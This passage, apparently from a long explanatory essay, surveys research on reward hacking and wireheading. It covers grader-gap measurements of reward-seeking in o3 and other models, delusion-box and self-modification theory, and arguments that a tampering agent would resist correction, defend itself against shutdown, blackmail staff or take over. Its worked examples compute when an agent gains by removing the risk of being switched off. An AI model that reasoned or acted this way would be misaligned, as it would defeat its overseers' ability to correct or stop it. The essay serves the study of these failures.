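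Nobody has established why the results differ. The models in the last experiment had already received safety training, which may have separated cheating from other misconduct. They also learned many different exploits, so they may have acquired a set of techniques without learning to represent themselves as cheats. Invented documents can't be necessary for the misconduct, because Anthropic also saw it when it described the exploits in the prompt instead.

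### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

Cheating is an unreliable sign that a model is aiming for reward. A model that cheats may have learned one exploit and nothing about graders. A model that does aim for reward may behave perfectly whenever it predicts that good behaviour will score best. In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published a way to tell these cases apart.

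Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, make two copies of a model and train them on opposite sets of invented documents. One copy learns that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, while the developer prefers ordinary loops. The other copy learns the reverse. Both copies then write programs, and the researchers count how often each uses a list comprehension:

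grader gap = (share of programs with the feature when the grader wants it and the developer does not) − (share when the developer wants it and the grader does not)

Suppose one copy uses list comprehensions in 80 per cent of its programs and the other in 30 per cent, a gap of 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the developer would have a negative gap, and a model that ignored both would have a gap of zero. If just reading about list comprehensions made the model use them more, both shares would rise and the gap would change little. The researchers repeated the comparison with the user or a fictional European law in place of the developer.

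The researchers applied the method to several versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during capability training, before any safety training. The gap in favour of the grader tended to grow over training. In comparisons without a grader, such as the user against the developer, the gap stayed closer to zero. So o3 was not simply becoming more obedient to whichever authority it had read about.

The method also works for honesty. In one test, a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can't finish its task without it. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise:

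| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Taught that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 per cent | 24 per cent | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87 per cent | 9 per cent | 78 points |

If we saw only the 9 per cent, the later version would look like the more honest of the two.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose training they knew more about. Redwood Research had trained one version of gpt-oss-120b to cheat on programming tasks. Its average gap on list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The documents did not mention the exploits it had learned, so the increase suggests a more general tendency to please graders. The gap grew much less in a cheating version of Kimi K2.5, from 2 points to 15, and Redwood had also judged that Kimi absorbed its training less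 deeply.

A small gap would be harder to interpret than a large one. Jose and Stastny's experiment shows that invented documents can change what a model says without changing its deeper associations, so a model that follows its grader might still show little gap if the documents didn't fully change its beliefs. A gap of 86 points is hard to explain that way. But even the original gpt-oss-120b had a gap of 33 points, so a model doesn't need special training in cheating for graders to affect its behaviour.

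Earlier work by OpenAI on o3 supports the same conclusion. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that o3 reasoned increasingly about how its tasks were graded or monitored as training went on, although successful cheating remained very rare. OpenAI found no sign of the malicious character seen in some emergent misalignment experiments. Reasoning about what a grader rewards can help a model score well even when the grader works properly, so closing every loophole might not prevent this reasoning.

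Later training, including safety training, reduced the model's reasoning about graders far more in some situations than in others. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, this reasoning fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of runs, and falsification fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. In an impossible programming task, the reasoning fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had stopped thinking about graders in the first test or had only stopped writing those thoughts down.

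### Tricks and aims

Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped. It can do this without any representation of a grader, because the difficulty of the test triggers the response. Using this trick takes no planning, though finding it may have required some. If an engineer stops the grader from accepting skipped tests, the model has no alternative until further training teaches it a new response.

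A model that aims for reward acts on a belief about what the grader will accept. Its behaviour changes when that belief changes, as the broken promises show. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also acted on such a belief, and they made a great effort because the belief was wrong. The racing boat, by contrast, earned a high score without any concept of a score.

Pursuing an aim doesn't always require much planning either. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of text indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model answered 4. It had to understand what the text implied about the grader, but then it needed only a single step. Choosing list comprehensions over loops is just as simple. A large grader gap therefore shows that a model follows what it believes about its reward, but not that it can carry out a long plan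 to get that reward.

After gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 discovered their own exploits, they cheated more on new tasks and sometimes invented new exploits. But they often failed because they gave up after trying their first idea or misjudged what would earn reward. In one maze task, they could have found the reward function by looking through the files. They seldom looked, but when they did, they exploited it successfully. Planning matters here because the models had to find out what the grader rewarded, whereas Højmark and colleagues told theirs.

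Aiming for reward does not explain all the misconduct in Anthropic's 2025 experiment. Weakening a detector earned the model no reward in that test, so it may have been acting on a general idea of itself as a rule-breaker. The researchers think some models may also develop goals related to reward and pursue them in new situations. Either way, a memorised trick like ending a program early could not produce sabotage or the framing of a colleague, because both take several steps towards a result.

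Whether a model has learned a particular trick or aims for reward matters most when developers try to correct it. Closing a loophole disables the trick that relied on it, and training can then replace the trick with honest work if honest work gets more reward. A model that aims for reward and can plan will look for another loophole or do honest work, depending on which it expects to get more reward. Punishing it for cheating may only teach it more about what the grader detects.

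## Mathematical models of agents offered a way to tamper

When a language model gives up on an exploit, an experimenter can't easily tell whether it planned badly or had no reason to go on. Theorists avoid this problem by assuming an agent that plans perfectly and working out what it would do if it could tamper. Such an agent can't lose its skills through faulty training, so if tampering cripples it, the cause must be what it values or what it can still observe, unless it has deliberately made itself simpler.

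Much of this work builds on AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but it is useful as a limit because if AIXI would tamper, making a similar agent more intelligent won't stop it from tampering.

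### A box that fakes observations

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave agents of this kind a "delusion box", which every observation passes through before it reaches the agent. At each step the agent acts on the world and also writes the program that the box runs, so it can replace any observation with one it chooses. The cleaning robot's strip of tape is a crude version of this box.

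Ring and Orseau compared four agents that choose actions in the same way but value different things. Each maximises a number called utility, which may or may not be a reward from outside.

| Agent | What gives it utility | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | Receiving reward | Yes, to fix the reward at 1, the maximum |
| Goal-seeker | Observations that show it has reached a goal | Yes, to fake those observations |
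| Prediction-seeker | Predicting its next observation correctly | Yes, to produce a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeker | Ruling out possible worlds | Not consistently |

The reinforcement learner's choice depends on how sure it is that the box exists. Let P be that probability, and let r be the average reward for honest work. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Honest work is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), which generously assumes that the agent would earn the full 1 in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

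P > 1/(2 − r)

If honest work earns 0.5, the agent needs to be about 67 per cent sure. If honest work earns 0.9, the agent needs to be about 91 per cent sure, because it has less to gain from tampering.

The goal-seeker needs much less convincing. In this model, each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal. If reaching it takes 20 steps in the real world but only five faked observations, the agent will use the box once it thinks there is more than about a 1 in 33,000 chance that the box exists.

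Knowledge is harder to fake. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview by Muehlhauser (2013), Orseau explains that an agent can't learn anything from information it has put into the world itself, because it already knows that information. He adds that the 2011 knowledge-seeking agent works properly only in worlds without randomness. Where there is randomness, it might mistake noise for information and watch a detuned television forever, much as the curious agents in the maze did. Orseau was then finishing work with Tor Lattimore and Hutter on a version without this fault.

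The three agents that use the box end up in different conditions. The reinforcement learner has to fake only one number, so it can still see the rest of the world. Ring and Orseau point out that it also keeps its capacity to reason, which they contrast with human drug use. That contrast seems too sharp, given how well many people with addictions can plan. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace the observations themselves, so they stop seeing the world. They can still reason perfectly, but they can't see an engineer and so can't respond to one.

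Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments look formal but are not complete proofs. Hibbard wanted a remedy for agents with ordinary goals, since few designers want an agent that values only knowledge. He proposed calculating utility from the agent's internal model of the world instead of directly from its observations. An agent that cares about clean floors would then gain nothing from a false picture of a clean floor, as long as its model included the delusion box. The remedy requires an accurate model, but *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* replies that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

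### Staying intact

Nothing could harm the agents in this first model, so using the box carried no risk. Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite an agent's program. In the simplest case, the only possible change turns the agent into a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to show a reward of 0.

The original agent gets a reward of 1 at every step through the box, and the simpleton gets nothing. The total reward therefore equals the number of steps the original program has survived. A reinforcement learner that knows how its world works will act exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its program unchanged. This failure is capacity-preserving because the agent, though it has completely abandoned its designers' task, still has to understand the world well enough to notice and avoid threats.

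Such an agent may still limit itself. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent thinks this environment likely enough, it never takes that action again, so it would not find out if the action later became harmless.

The blinded agents face a harder choice, because they need real observations to stay safe. A goal-seeker might find a safe place before it starts faking observations. Ring and Orseau suggest that it could make itself safe by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. It might also reach its goal honestly, if that were less dangerous. A prediction-seeker has to accept some wrong predictions whenever it looks at the real world, but Ring and Orseau still expect it to be strongly drawn to the box. The knowledge-seeker also protects its program, but only so that it can keep learning.

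The result for the reinforcement learner depends on the simpleton receiving a reward of 0. If the simpleton's box also showed 1 forever, the agent would lose no reward by becoming a simpleton, and maximizing reward would no longer require survival.

### An offer to become simple

Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, examined that kind of bargain, which they called the Simpleton Gambit, with the same four types of agent. As LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* explains it, an agent is offered more reward than it could get in any other way, but it has to change itself so that it can only take one default action from then on. An agent that maximises utility accepts, and after that it can no longer plan. If it was wrong about the offer, it will get very little and be unable to do anything about it.

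Whether an agent accepts an offer to tamper depends on which goal it uses to judge the result. In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch imagines an agent whose current goal appears on a screen and may change at each step. If the agent judges everything by the goal it will have at the end, it always accepts, since that goal will be fully satisfied.

Heinisch preferred an agent that adds up how satisfied it will be at each step, according to the goal it has at that step. This agent accepts the offer to tamper if the later gain is greater than the immediate loss. Suppose it normally gets 0.9 per step, but accepting would make it lose the 0.9 now and get 1 at every later step. It would gain 0.1 at each later step, so it accepts if at least ten later steps count. A longer horizon makes this agent more willing to cripple itself, whereas the rats starved because their horizon was too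 short.

Heinisch invited readers to find flaws in her preferred design. One replied that the agent would give itself goals that were easy to satisfy. She agreed that it probably would, depending on how much time it had left and how much doing so would set back its current goal.

Another commenter suggested an agent that judges the whole future by its current goal but knows that a changed version of itself would act on a different one. It declines the offer because a simpleton would do little for the current goal. A two-step game from the same discussion illustrates why foreseeing the change matters. The agent sends A or B, and then A or B again:

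| Sequence | Value under current goal | Value under changed goal |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 10 | −1 |
| A, then B | −1 | 10 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0 |
| B, then B | 1 | 1 |

Suppose an agent's goal will change between its two moves. An agent that overlooks this starts with A, expecting 10, but its changed self then sends B, and the result is worth −1 by the original goal. An agent that foresees the change can't prevent it, but it can start with B, which leaves its later self with better options and earns 1.

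### Three ways to judge a changed self

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved theorems about agents that can rewrite themselves at any step. Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for legal moves and for winning. A bug lets it submit a command instead of a move, and the command sets its utility to 1 whatever happens.

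Everitt, Filan and colleagues distinguish three agents by how they would evaluate this command. A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have then. An ignorant agent uses its current function and assumes it will keep choosing moves as it does now. A realistic agent also uses its current function but takes into account that its changed self would choose differently.

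As an illustration, suppose the agent now earns 0.6 per step at chess. After the command it would have no reason to prefer one move to another, and suppose its aimless play would then earn only 0.1 by the old standard. With γ = 0.9, the three agents value their options as follows:

| Agent | Keep playing | Submit the command |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

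The hedonistic agent submits the command because 10 is the highest value possible at this γ. Under the theorem, it can combine the command with any action in the world. Like the robot that gave every future the maximum score, it then has no basis for choosing between moves, although it still knows how to play chess.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues say that such an agent might not mind whether people shut it down, or might care only about surviving to enjoy its false utility, but they leave open when each would happen. The answer seems to depend partly on whether the agent judges each later step by the function it will have at that step. If it does, and an engineer is about to restore the chess function, the agent expects 1 now and 0.6 per step afterwards, worth 6.4 in total. Protecting its new function keeps the total at 10. If the agent instead judges every step by its new function, the total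 is 10 even if the engineer restores the old one, so it has no reason to interfere.

The ignorant agent can cripple itself by accident. It values every change to itself equally because it never considers that the change will affect its later choices, so it has no reason to avoid harmful ones. A robot of this kind might delete its navigation program to free up memory, even with no reward for doing so, and still expect to drive to its charging dock.

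The realistic agent rejects the command because its changed self would win fewer games. An agent that acts optimally by its original utility function never chooses a successor that would act worse in some possible situation, because that choice would lower expected utility. The proof then applies the same reasoning to the successor's own choices. The agent may still change itself in harmless ways, for instance to run faster.

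This result covers changes to the utility function but not to the information the function receives, so a realistic agent might still alter the chess program to report wins that never happened. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a companion paper, addresses that problem. It distinguishes the reward an agent ought to get from the reward it observes, and represents a broken sensor as a function that turns every true reward into the same observed one. If an agent's utility is simply the observed reward, keeping its utility function intact gives it no reason to leave the sensor alone.

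The realistic agent best preserves its ability to plan, but it also resists correction. If its designers made a mistake in the original utility function, it will try to stop them from fixing it. It might also switch off its own learning or exploration if these lower the utility it expects.

### Reading incentives off a diagram

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues later used diagrams to find out when an agent might gain by tampering. An arrow from one thing to another means that the first can affect the second. For an ordinary reinforcement learner whose reward function can change, two of the routes from an action to a reward are:

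- action → state of the world → reward
- action → reward function → reward

The designers want the agent to use the first route, for example by moving diamonds to a goal area. The second route is tampering. However capable the agent becomes, it can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to a reward it counts.

An arrow means only that one thing can affect another, and in a particular case the effect may be zero. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues therefore don't treat a path of arrows as proof, and conclude that a standard agent "may" have a reason to tamper with its reward function.

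They tried out several designs on their grid puzzle with rocks and diamonds. The reward at each step is

R = D × (diamonds in the goal area) + K × (rocks in the goal area)

where D and K are settings of −1 or +1. The intended settings are D = 1 and K = −1, but the puzzle starts with settings that wrongly reward rocks instead of diamonds. Walking past the user corrects them, and stepping on a setting's tile flips it. With two diamonds and three rocks in the goal area, the intended reward is −1. An agent that has set both to +1 gets 5.

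One remedy is for the agent to judge every plan by its current reward function, even for steps at which it will have a different one. This removes the arrow from the later reward function to the rewards the agent counts now. Flipping K tomorrow would not make tomorrow's rocks worth more under today's reward function. Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed this design for agents that can rewrite their own code.

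A longer path remains:

action → later reward function → later action → later state → reward

The later reward function still matters because it determines what the agent will do. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to keep its current function. In the puzzle, it avoids both the user and the settings, and it gathers rocks because it started with the wrong settings. This is the realistic agent of 2016, which resisted correction in the same way.

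The designers can also remove the longer path by making the agent plan as if it would choose all its future actions by its current reward function. The agent then gains nothing by protecting or changing the function. In the puzzle, it gathers diamonds as intended, without avoiding the user or touching the settings. But its plans rest on a false assumption, and it won't protect its reward function from accidents. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues write that the choice between the two designs depends on whether that protection matters more than letting the user make changes.

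Some existing learning methods may already resemble one or the other. Some versions of SARSA, which learns the value of what the agent will actually do next, may produce agents that take future changes into account. Q-learning, which assumes the agent will next take the action it currently estimates to be best, may produce agents that ignore them.

These conclusions require that the reward function affects nothing except the agent's own choices, and that rewards depend only on the state of the world. The conclusion about the agent that protects its reward function also requires that the function carries no information about what will happen next. Real systems can violate these conditions. For example, if people can inspect an agent's reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

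Two other designs allow an agent to accept corrections. The first treats the user's corrections as evidence about what the user wants, and in the puzzle its agent goes straight to the user to find out. The second maximises the reward function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. Both agents may still seek information in harmful ways, such as interrogating the user by force. The first could also dismiss a valid correction if its designers made wrong assumptions about how corrections reflect the user's wishes. The second could ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

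### When a tamperer defends itself

None of these results settles whether an agent that has tampered will protect its reward. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how much the answer depends on the discount factor.

An agent already gets 1 per step from an exploit. At every step there is a 5 per cent chance that people will shut it off for good. It can simply enjoy the reward, or it can spend ten steps without reward on ending the danger, with the same risk during each of them. Since it survives each step with a probability of 0.95, the two plans are worth

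enjoying = 1/(1 − 0.95γ)

defending = (0.95γ)¹⁰/(1 − γ)

| γ | Enjoying | Defending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 2.1 |
| 0.97 | 12.7 | 14.7 |
| 0.99 | 16.8 | 54 |

The agent's behavior changes at a discount factor, γ, of about 0.965. Below that, the agent keeps collecting its reward until someone shuts it off, even if it knows exactly how to prevent this. Above it, the same agent with the same exploit tries to remove the danger, although it has only about a 60 per cent chance of surviving the attempt. Africa and Ting's lemma didn't depend on the discount factor because, in its setting, nobody could take the exploit away.

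Whether the agent defends itself also depends on the size of the risk. At γ = 0.99 and a risk of 0.1 per cent per step, enjoying is worth 91.0 and defending 89.5, so the agent doesn't defend itself. It doesn't at a risk of 50 per cent either, because it would almost certainly be shut off before it finished. An agent that doesn't defend itself against a very small or very large risk may therefore still be planning far ahead.

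The ten steps without reward matter just as much, because an exploit that runs by itself leaves the agent free to plan for its safety. A rat had to press a lever for each burst of current, so it couldn't eat at the same time, but Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner can leave the box set to 1 and act freely in the world. If the agent in the example could defend itself while still collecting its reward, defending would be worth 61.9 at γ = 0.99, compared with 16.8 for enjoying. Defending would then be better at every γ above zero, though at 0.5 the advantage would be less than a ten-thousandth of a point.

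A removable danger also changes when an agent would accept the offer to become simple. Suppose the offer gives a reward of 1 per step and stays open, and a simpleton faces the same 5 per cent risk. An agent with γ = 0.99 that accepts at once gets an expected discounted reward of 16.8, because a simpleton can't defend itself. If it first spends ten unrewarded steps ending the danger, it gets 54. It would therefore stay capable until it was safe, and then accept the offer.

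All of this assumes that being shut off counts as 0 and that rewards are positive. If rewards ran from −1 to 0 and being off still counted as 0, an agent earning the maximum reward would gain nothing by staying on, and one earning less would do better switched off.

### From tampering to catastrophe

Some researchers argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would go much further to defend itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites an analysis by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) of the limiting case, an advanced agent that intervenes in the provision of its own reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that such tampering could lead to disaster, and compares the agent to a grizzly bear that performs for fish. Once the bear understands where the fish come from, it has no reason to keep performing for the trainer.

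The argument starts with an AI that could overwrite the memory location holding its reward. It could then get the maximum reward at every step, even when it hasn't satisfied any human request. Before it can do this safely, the prospect already gives it a reason to preserve itself, gain power and deceive people about its plans. After it has tampered, people could still turn it off, which may give it a reason to disempower or eliminate them.

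To get to that conclusion, one has to assume that:

- the agent chooses its actions for the reward signal it expects, and knows that it could control that signal directly;
- it counts rewards far into the future;
- it is able to seize control of the signal and keep it against opposition;
- removing people's power to interfere is a better plan than any alternative.

The first assumption may fail because of how designers build the agent, or because of what it learns. An agent that judges plans by its present reward function doesn't gain by rewriting that function, although it may still have a reason to feed its sensors false inputs. If a system learned its aims in training, researchers can't tell from its training rewards whether it learned to pursue the task or the signal, because doing the task and receiving the signal normally coincided. Measurements by OpenAI and Apollo Research suggest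 that language models differ a lot in which of the two they pursue, even when researchers have trained them to cheat.

The causal diagrams also don't establish the first assumption, because a diagram of this kind can only show that an incentive is absent. *The Veto Variable* argues that an agent will treat the people who enforce its goal as one more part of the environment to shape, and describes the incentive to do so as formally derived. The 2016 theorem on hedonistic agents does establish an incentive, but it is for the agent to change its own utility function, in a model where nobody can interfere. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues also modelled agents that keep learning while in use, and left the details for other kinds of training to later work.

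The second assumption matters a lot, as the illustration shows. At γ = 0.99, removing a risk of 0.1 per cent per step wasn't worth ten unrewarded steps. At γ = 0.9999 it is, because defending is then worth about 9,890 and enjoying only about 909. An agent that wanted the maximum reward until the end of time would have a reason to remove even very small dangers, while one that counted only the next few steps would not. Designers can choose the discount factor used in training, although the finished system may not follow it exactly.

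The third assumption is about ability, which perfect planning doesn't guarantee. AIXI can find the best available action, but that action may still fail if the agent can only move a joystick. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had far more options, yet they did little to prepare for being shut down.

The last assumption seems the weakest. Hiding and negotiating might also keep an agent safe, as Ring and Orseau suggested for their goal-seeker, and attacking people could increase the danger by giving them a reason to shut the agent off. But any bargain leaves people able to change their minds. If they had a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so at each step, the agent with γ = 0.99 would lose about nine of its possible 100 points, and it would have a reason to recover those points whenever it could without giving up reward or running a greater risk. The theorems on self-modification don't compare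 these strategies, so the choice between them depends on facts about the agent's situation that the models leave out.

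## The dispute over which failure is more dangerous

Some writers think an AI that tampers with its reward would be fairly safe, because they expect it to give itself the maximum reward and then leave the world alone. Others expect it to fight to keep its reward, and some doubt that training produces an AI that wants reward at all.

### The safety valve

The best-known version of the reassuring view is a tongue-in-cheek tweet by the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, quoted in *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*. Bach predicted that no superintelligent AI would "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". The philosopher Nick Bostrom had imagined an AI that turns the whole Earth into paperclip factories. Bach's AI would notice how much work that involves, alter itself to stop caring about paperclips, and take life easy, like the hero of the film The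 Big Lebowski.

Defenders of the reassuring view argue that almost every plan that ends in human extinction is long and risky, and that an agent maximising a score can usually get the same score by a shorter route. An AI rewarded for smiling faces could fill the solar system with tiny ones, but feeding its own cameras a picture of a smile would be quicker. A common reply is that the AI would understand that the picture doesn't count. Defenders find this inconsistent, because the people who give this reply also think it is extremely hard to make an AI grasp what its designers meant. That is a fair point about a single AI, but in a world with many AIs, it takes only one that misunderstands its designers in a dangerous way to cause a disaster.

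Bach's remark also implies that effort is worth avoiding in itself, but a reward maximiser would avoid effort only if it reduced reward. Such an AI would take the easy hack first because it brings reward sooner. After that it would have nothing else to do, and if years of hard work would make its reward slightly more secure, it would have no obvious reason to avoid them.

The same page quotes an earlier example from Stanisław Lem's 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*, in which intelligent machines look for the easiest way out of their tasks. Some pretend to be stupid so that people will leave them alone. They would look like crippled agents, although they had lost none of their abilities.

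The risk researcher David Manheim made a more careful argument in 2019. An AI becomes superintelligent only after a long period of improvement, and an easy hack along the way would give it more reward than learning something difficult. A hackable reward therefore acts as a safety valve that stops an AI before it becomes dangerous. Research that makes tampering harder might remove this protection, so that an AI becomes very capable before it can cheat. Manheim concluded that moderate progress in safety could be more dangerous than very little, though he called this the most speculative part of his argument.

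Some later experiments fit the first half of this argument. Llama learned to give its own summaries full marks and got worse at summarising, and the models that answered 1 to every maths problem stopped learning. But each of these failures ended only one training run, and people could still start another with a better reward.

### What a tamperer still has to lose

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, argued in one of two replies to Manheim that an AI with a hacked reward would want to protect it from anyone who might shut the AI down or undo the hack, and that the only sure protection might be to take over. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne later made a similar argument more formally. The argument depends heavily on how far ahead the AI looks, as the discount factor example showed.

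Wei Dai's other reply applies even if the AI does nothing. Its builders would switch it off and try a different design, because people want AI that gets things done. Companies would therefore fix the tampering themselves, whether or not safety researchers helped. This is roughly what has happened since. Developers kept working on the cheating they saw in models such as o3, and the best current models cheat less and are more capable. Manheim answered that he had mainly wanted people to consider this possible downside when choosing between safety projects.

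Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that even an agent that only stimulates itself may seek unlimited resources. If its reward has no upper limit, more hardware might let it register more reward. If its reward is capped, extra resources can still reduce the chance of an interruption, which never quite reaches zero.

Byrnes (2025), in *Reward button alignment*, quotes a scheme from the same book for making rebellion unattractive to an AI. The AI values secret number sequences that its operators hand out one at a time and can quickly destroy. The first sequence gives it 99 per cent of all the value it could get, the next gives it 99 per cent of what remains, and so on. Rebelling carries at least a 2 per cent risk of losing the next sequence, compared with less than 1 per cent for cooperating.

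The arithmetic favours cooperating, but only narrowly. If a failed rebellion loses everything and a successful one secures everything, rebelling is worth at most 0.98 of the maximum. Cooperating is worth more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, even if the AI counts only the next sequence. But if the AI sees a 3 per cent chance that its operators will die, change their minds or otherwise permanently stop rewarding it, cooperating is worth at most 0.97, and rebelling may be better. Bostrom himself warned that an AI might distrust its operators in this way. Byrnes adds that the details assume designers can give an AI a final goal directly, which current training methods don't allow.

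An AI could also cripple itself and leave something dangerous behind. In one reply to Manheim, a hypothetical AI wants as much current as possible to flow through one of its own wires. It writes a second AI that cares only about that current, then burns itself out. The second AI retrieves the fried circuit boards from the rubbish and uses everything it can seize to protect and power them. For this to happen, the first AI must be able to build a successor before it finds the hack that destroys it. It must also care about what happens afterwards, because a very short-sighted AI would burn itself out immediately.

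The successor could also be a copy of the agent. Byrnes (2025) suggests in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* that a laboratory AI that wants to wirehead would benefit from having a copy of itself on the internet, because the copy could blackmail the staff into setting the original's reward to the maximum.

### Could it edit its expectations instead?

Another participant in the 2019 discussion asked why an AI would bother to take over the world when it could rewrite its own expectations so that it was certain of survival and had nothing left to worry about. The reply was that the AI would judge this change by its current expectations.

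The agent in the earlier example gets 1 per step from an exploit, with a 5 per cent risk at each step that people will shut it off. At γ = 0.99, its future is worth 16.8. If it edits its expectations to put the risk at zero, it will then value its future at 100. But the actual risk will be unchanged, so by its current estimate the edited future is worth no more than 16.8. Spending ten steps on removing the danger is worth 54. An agent that wants future reward will therefore remove the danger, whereas one that wants a high estimate will edit its expectations.

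The person who raised the objection also described how an AI might change itself by mistake. A robot rewarded for blue pixels in its camera image might notice that a number in some program rises with its reward. Without realizing that the program is part of itself, it might then overwrite the number with a huge one.

People have some protection against this kind of mistake. Tomasik (2014) notes that we can't change our beliefs at will, because conscious control has no direct connection to where the brain stores them. Software that can write to its own memory might lack that barrier, so an AI could disable itself by editing its expectations. But nobody can rely on this happening. An AI that correctly predicts the effects of the edit has no reason to make it unless it values the expectations themselves.

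### Does training on reward make an AI want reward?

Most of these arguments assume an AI that cares about its reward signal. In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reinforcement learning need not produce such an AI, summarizing his view as "reward is not the optimization target".

Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. In the methods Turner discusses, each reward strengthens the computations that led to it. While the robot is working, those computations concern rubbish and bins, so it learns to care about them. Later it finds out what the button does and considers pressing it. By its present values this is a bad plan, because pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of putting rubbish in bins. Many people refuse to try cocaine for much the same reason, even though they know how rewarding it is.

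One objection is that training selects whatever earns the most reward, so it should produce a system that aims for reward. Turner replies that evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, yet people don't primarily want to do that. If reward arrives exactly when the rubbish reaches the bin, training selects for an interest in rubbish as strongly as for an interest in reward.

Another objection is that a simple training method can produce a system that does its own, more sophisticated planning, which could aim for reward. Developers also apply selection pressure by keeping the designs that score well and abandoning the rest. A participant in the discussion of *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* thought this pressure was probably too weak to produce policies that aim for reward.

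Turner became less confident in 2025. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there. A model may also have learned the stereotype that clever AIs are obsessed with reward, and act accordingly. Turner still predicts that standard training won't produce a model that reliably chooses reward without the finished task over the finished task without reward. To prove him wrong, a model would have to make that choice more than 70 per cent of the time across varied situations, and also try to influence the reward signal itself.

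OpenAI and Apollo Research found that some models follow what they believe a grader rewards, but this does not meet Turner's standard because a model can satisfy a grader without touching the reward signal. The difference may not matter much for safety. A commenter on *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* thinks that in some coding situations o3 wants to "solve the task" and would not short-circuit its reward if it could, but that what o3 treats as "the task" is closer to what earns reward than to what people intended. If that tendency grows, the commenter expects it to be about as dangerous as an AI that wants only reward.

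If Turner is right, one danger goes away, but so does a safeguard, because an AI that cares about something in the world won't stop when it finds its reward signal. It may even want to control the signal so that nobody can change its values. Tomasik reached a similar conclusion in 2014. He expected simple learners to wirehead by accident and get stuck, like a light-seeking robot pressed against a bulb. He thought AIs with a good model of the world would mostly avoid wireheading and might spread into space to gather resources, so on his account the AIs that get stuck are harmless mainly because they are simple.

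Byrnes takes a position between these views. He expects a future AI that learns roughly as the brain does to want whatever noticeable event reliably comes just before its reward. Designers could exploit this by turning off its other drives, showing it a video feed of someone pressing a button, and rewarding it after each press. He thinks a few presses would be enough, because a person will plan to return to a restaurant after just one delicious meal there.

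Such an AI would be very useful for a while. Byrnes imagines giving it $100,000 and promising to press the button if it makes $1 billion. Its owner would wait a year before pressing, so that lawyers and accountants could look for wrongdoing. But he calls this a terrible plan, because the AI would seize the button as soon as it could. It might force people to press the button or build a robot to press it, and would probably want to get rid of anyone who could interfere. A reader objected that people with an addiction often want to stop wanting the drug, like the woman who asked her family to take away her stimulator. Byrnes replied that this wish comes from a person's other drives, which his imagined designers have switched off in the AI.

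### How far ahead a reward-seeker looks

An AI that wants reward may care only about reward in the near term. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) considers an AI that cares only about reward in the current episode, meaning all the actions that share a reward with its current one. If the episode ends once the AI has built a single piece of software, it has too little time to take over the world, but taking over becomes a much more plausible way to get a high reward if the AI treats its whole deployment as one episode.

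An episode can be shorter than a conversation, or it can span several conversations that contribute to one shared reward. If developers reward a model separately for checking its own work, the checking is a new episode, and the model has no reason to cover up mistakes from the earlier one. It is unclear what such a model would do once nobody is calculating a reward, but Redwood Research thinks it may act as though it were still in training.

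Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) gives three reasons why short-sighted reward-seekers may be manageable:

- They are cheap to satisfy, since developers can usually give them the reward they want at little cost.
- They are selfish. A copy that monitors another copy gains nothing by hiding its misconduct, and may earn reward by reporting it.
- They are likely to give themselves away, because they can't wait years for a better opportunity.

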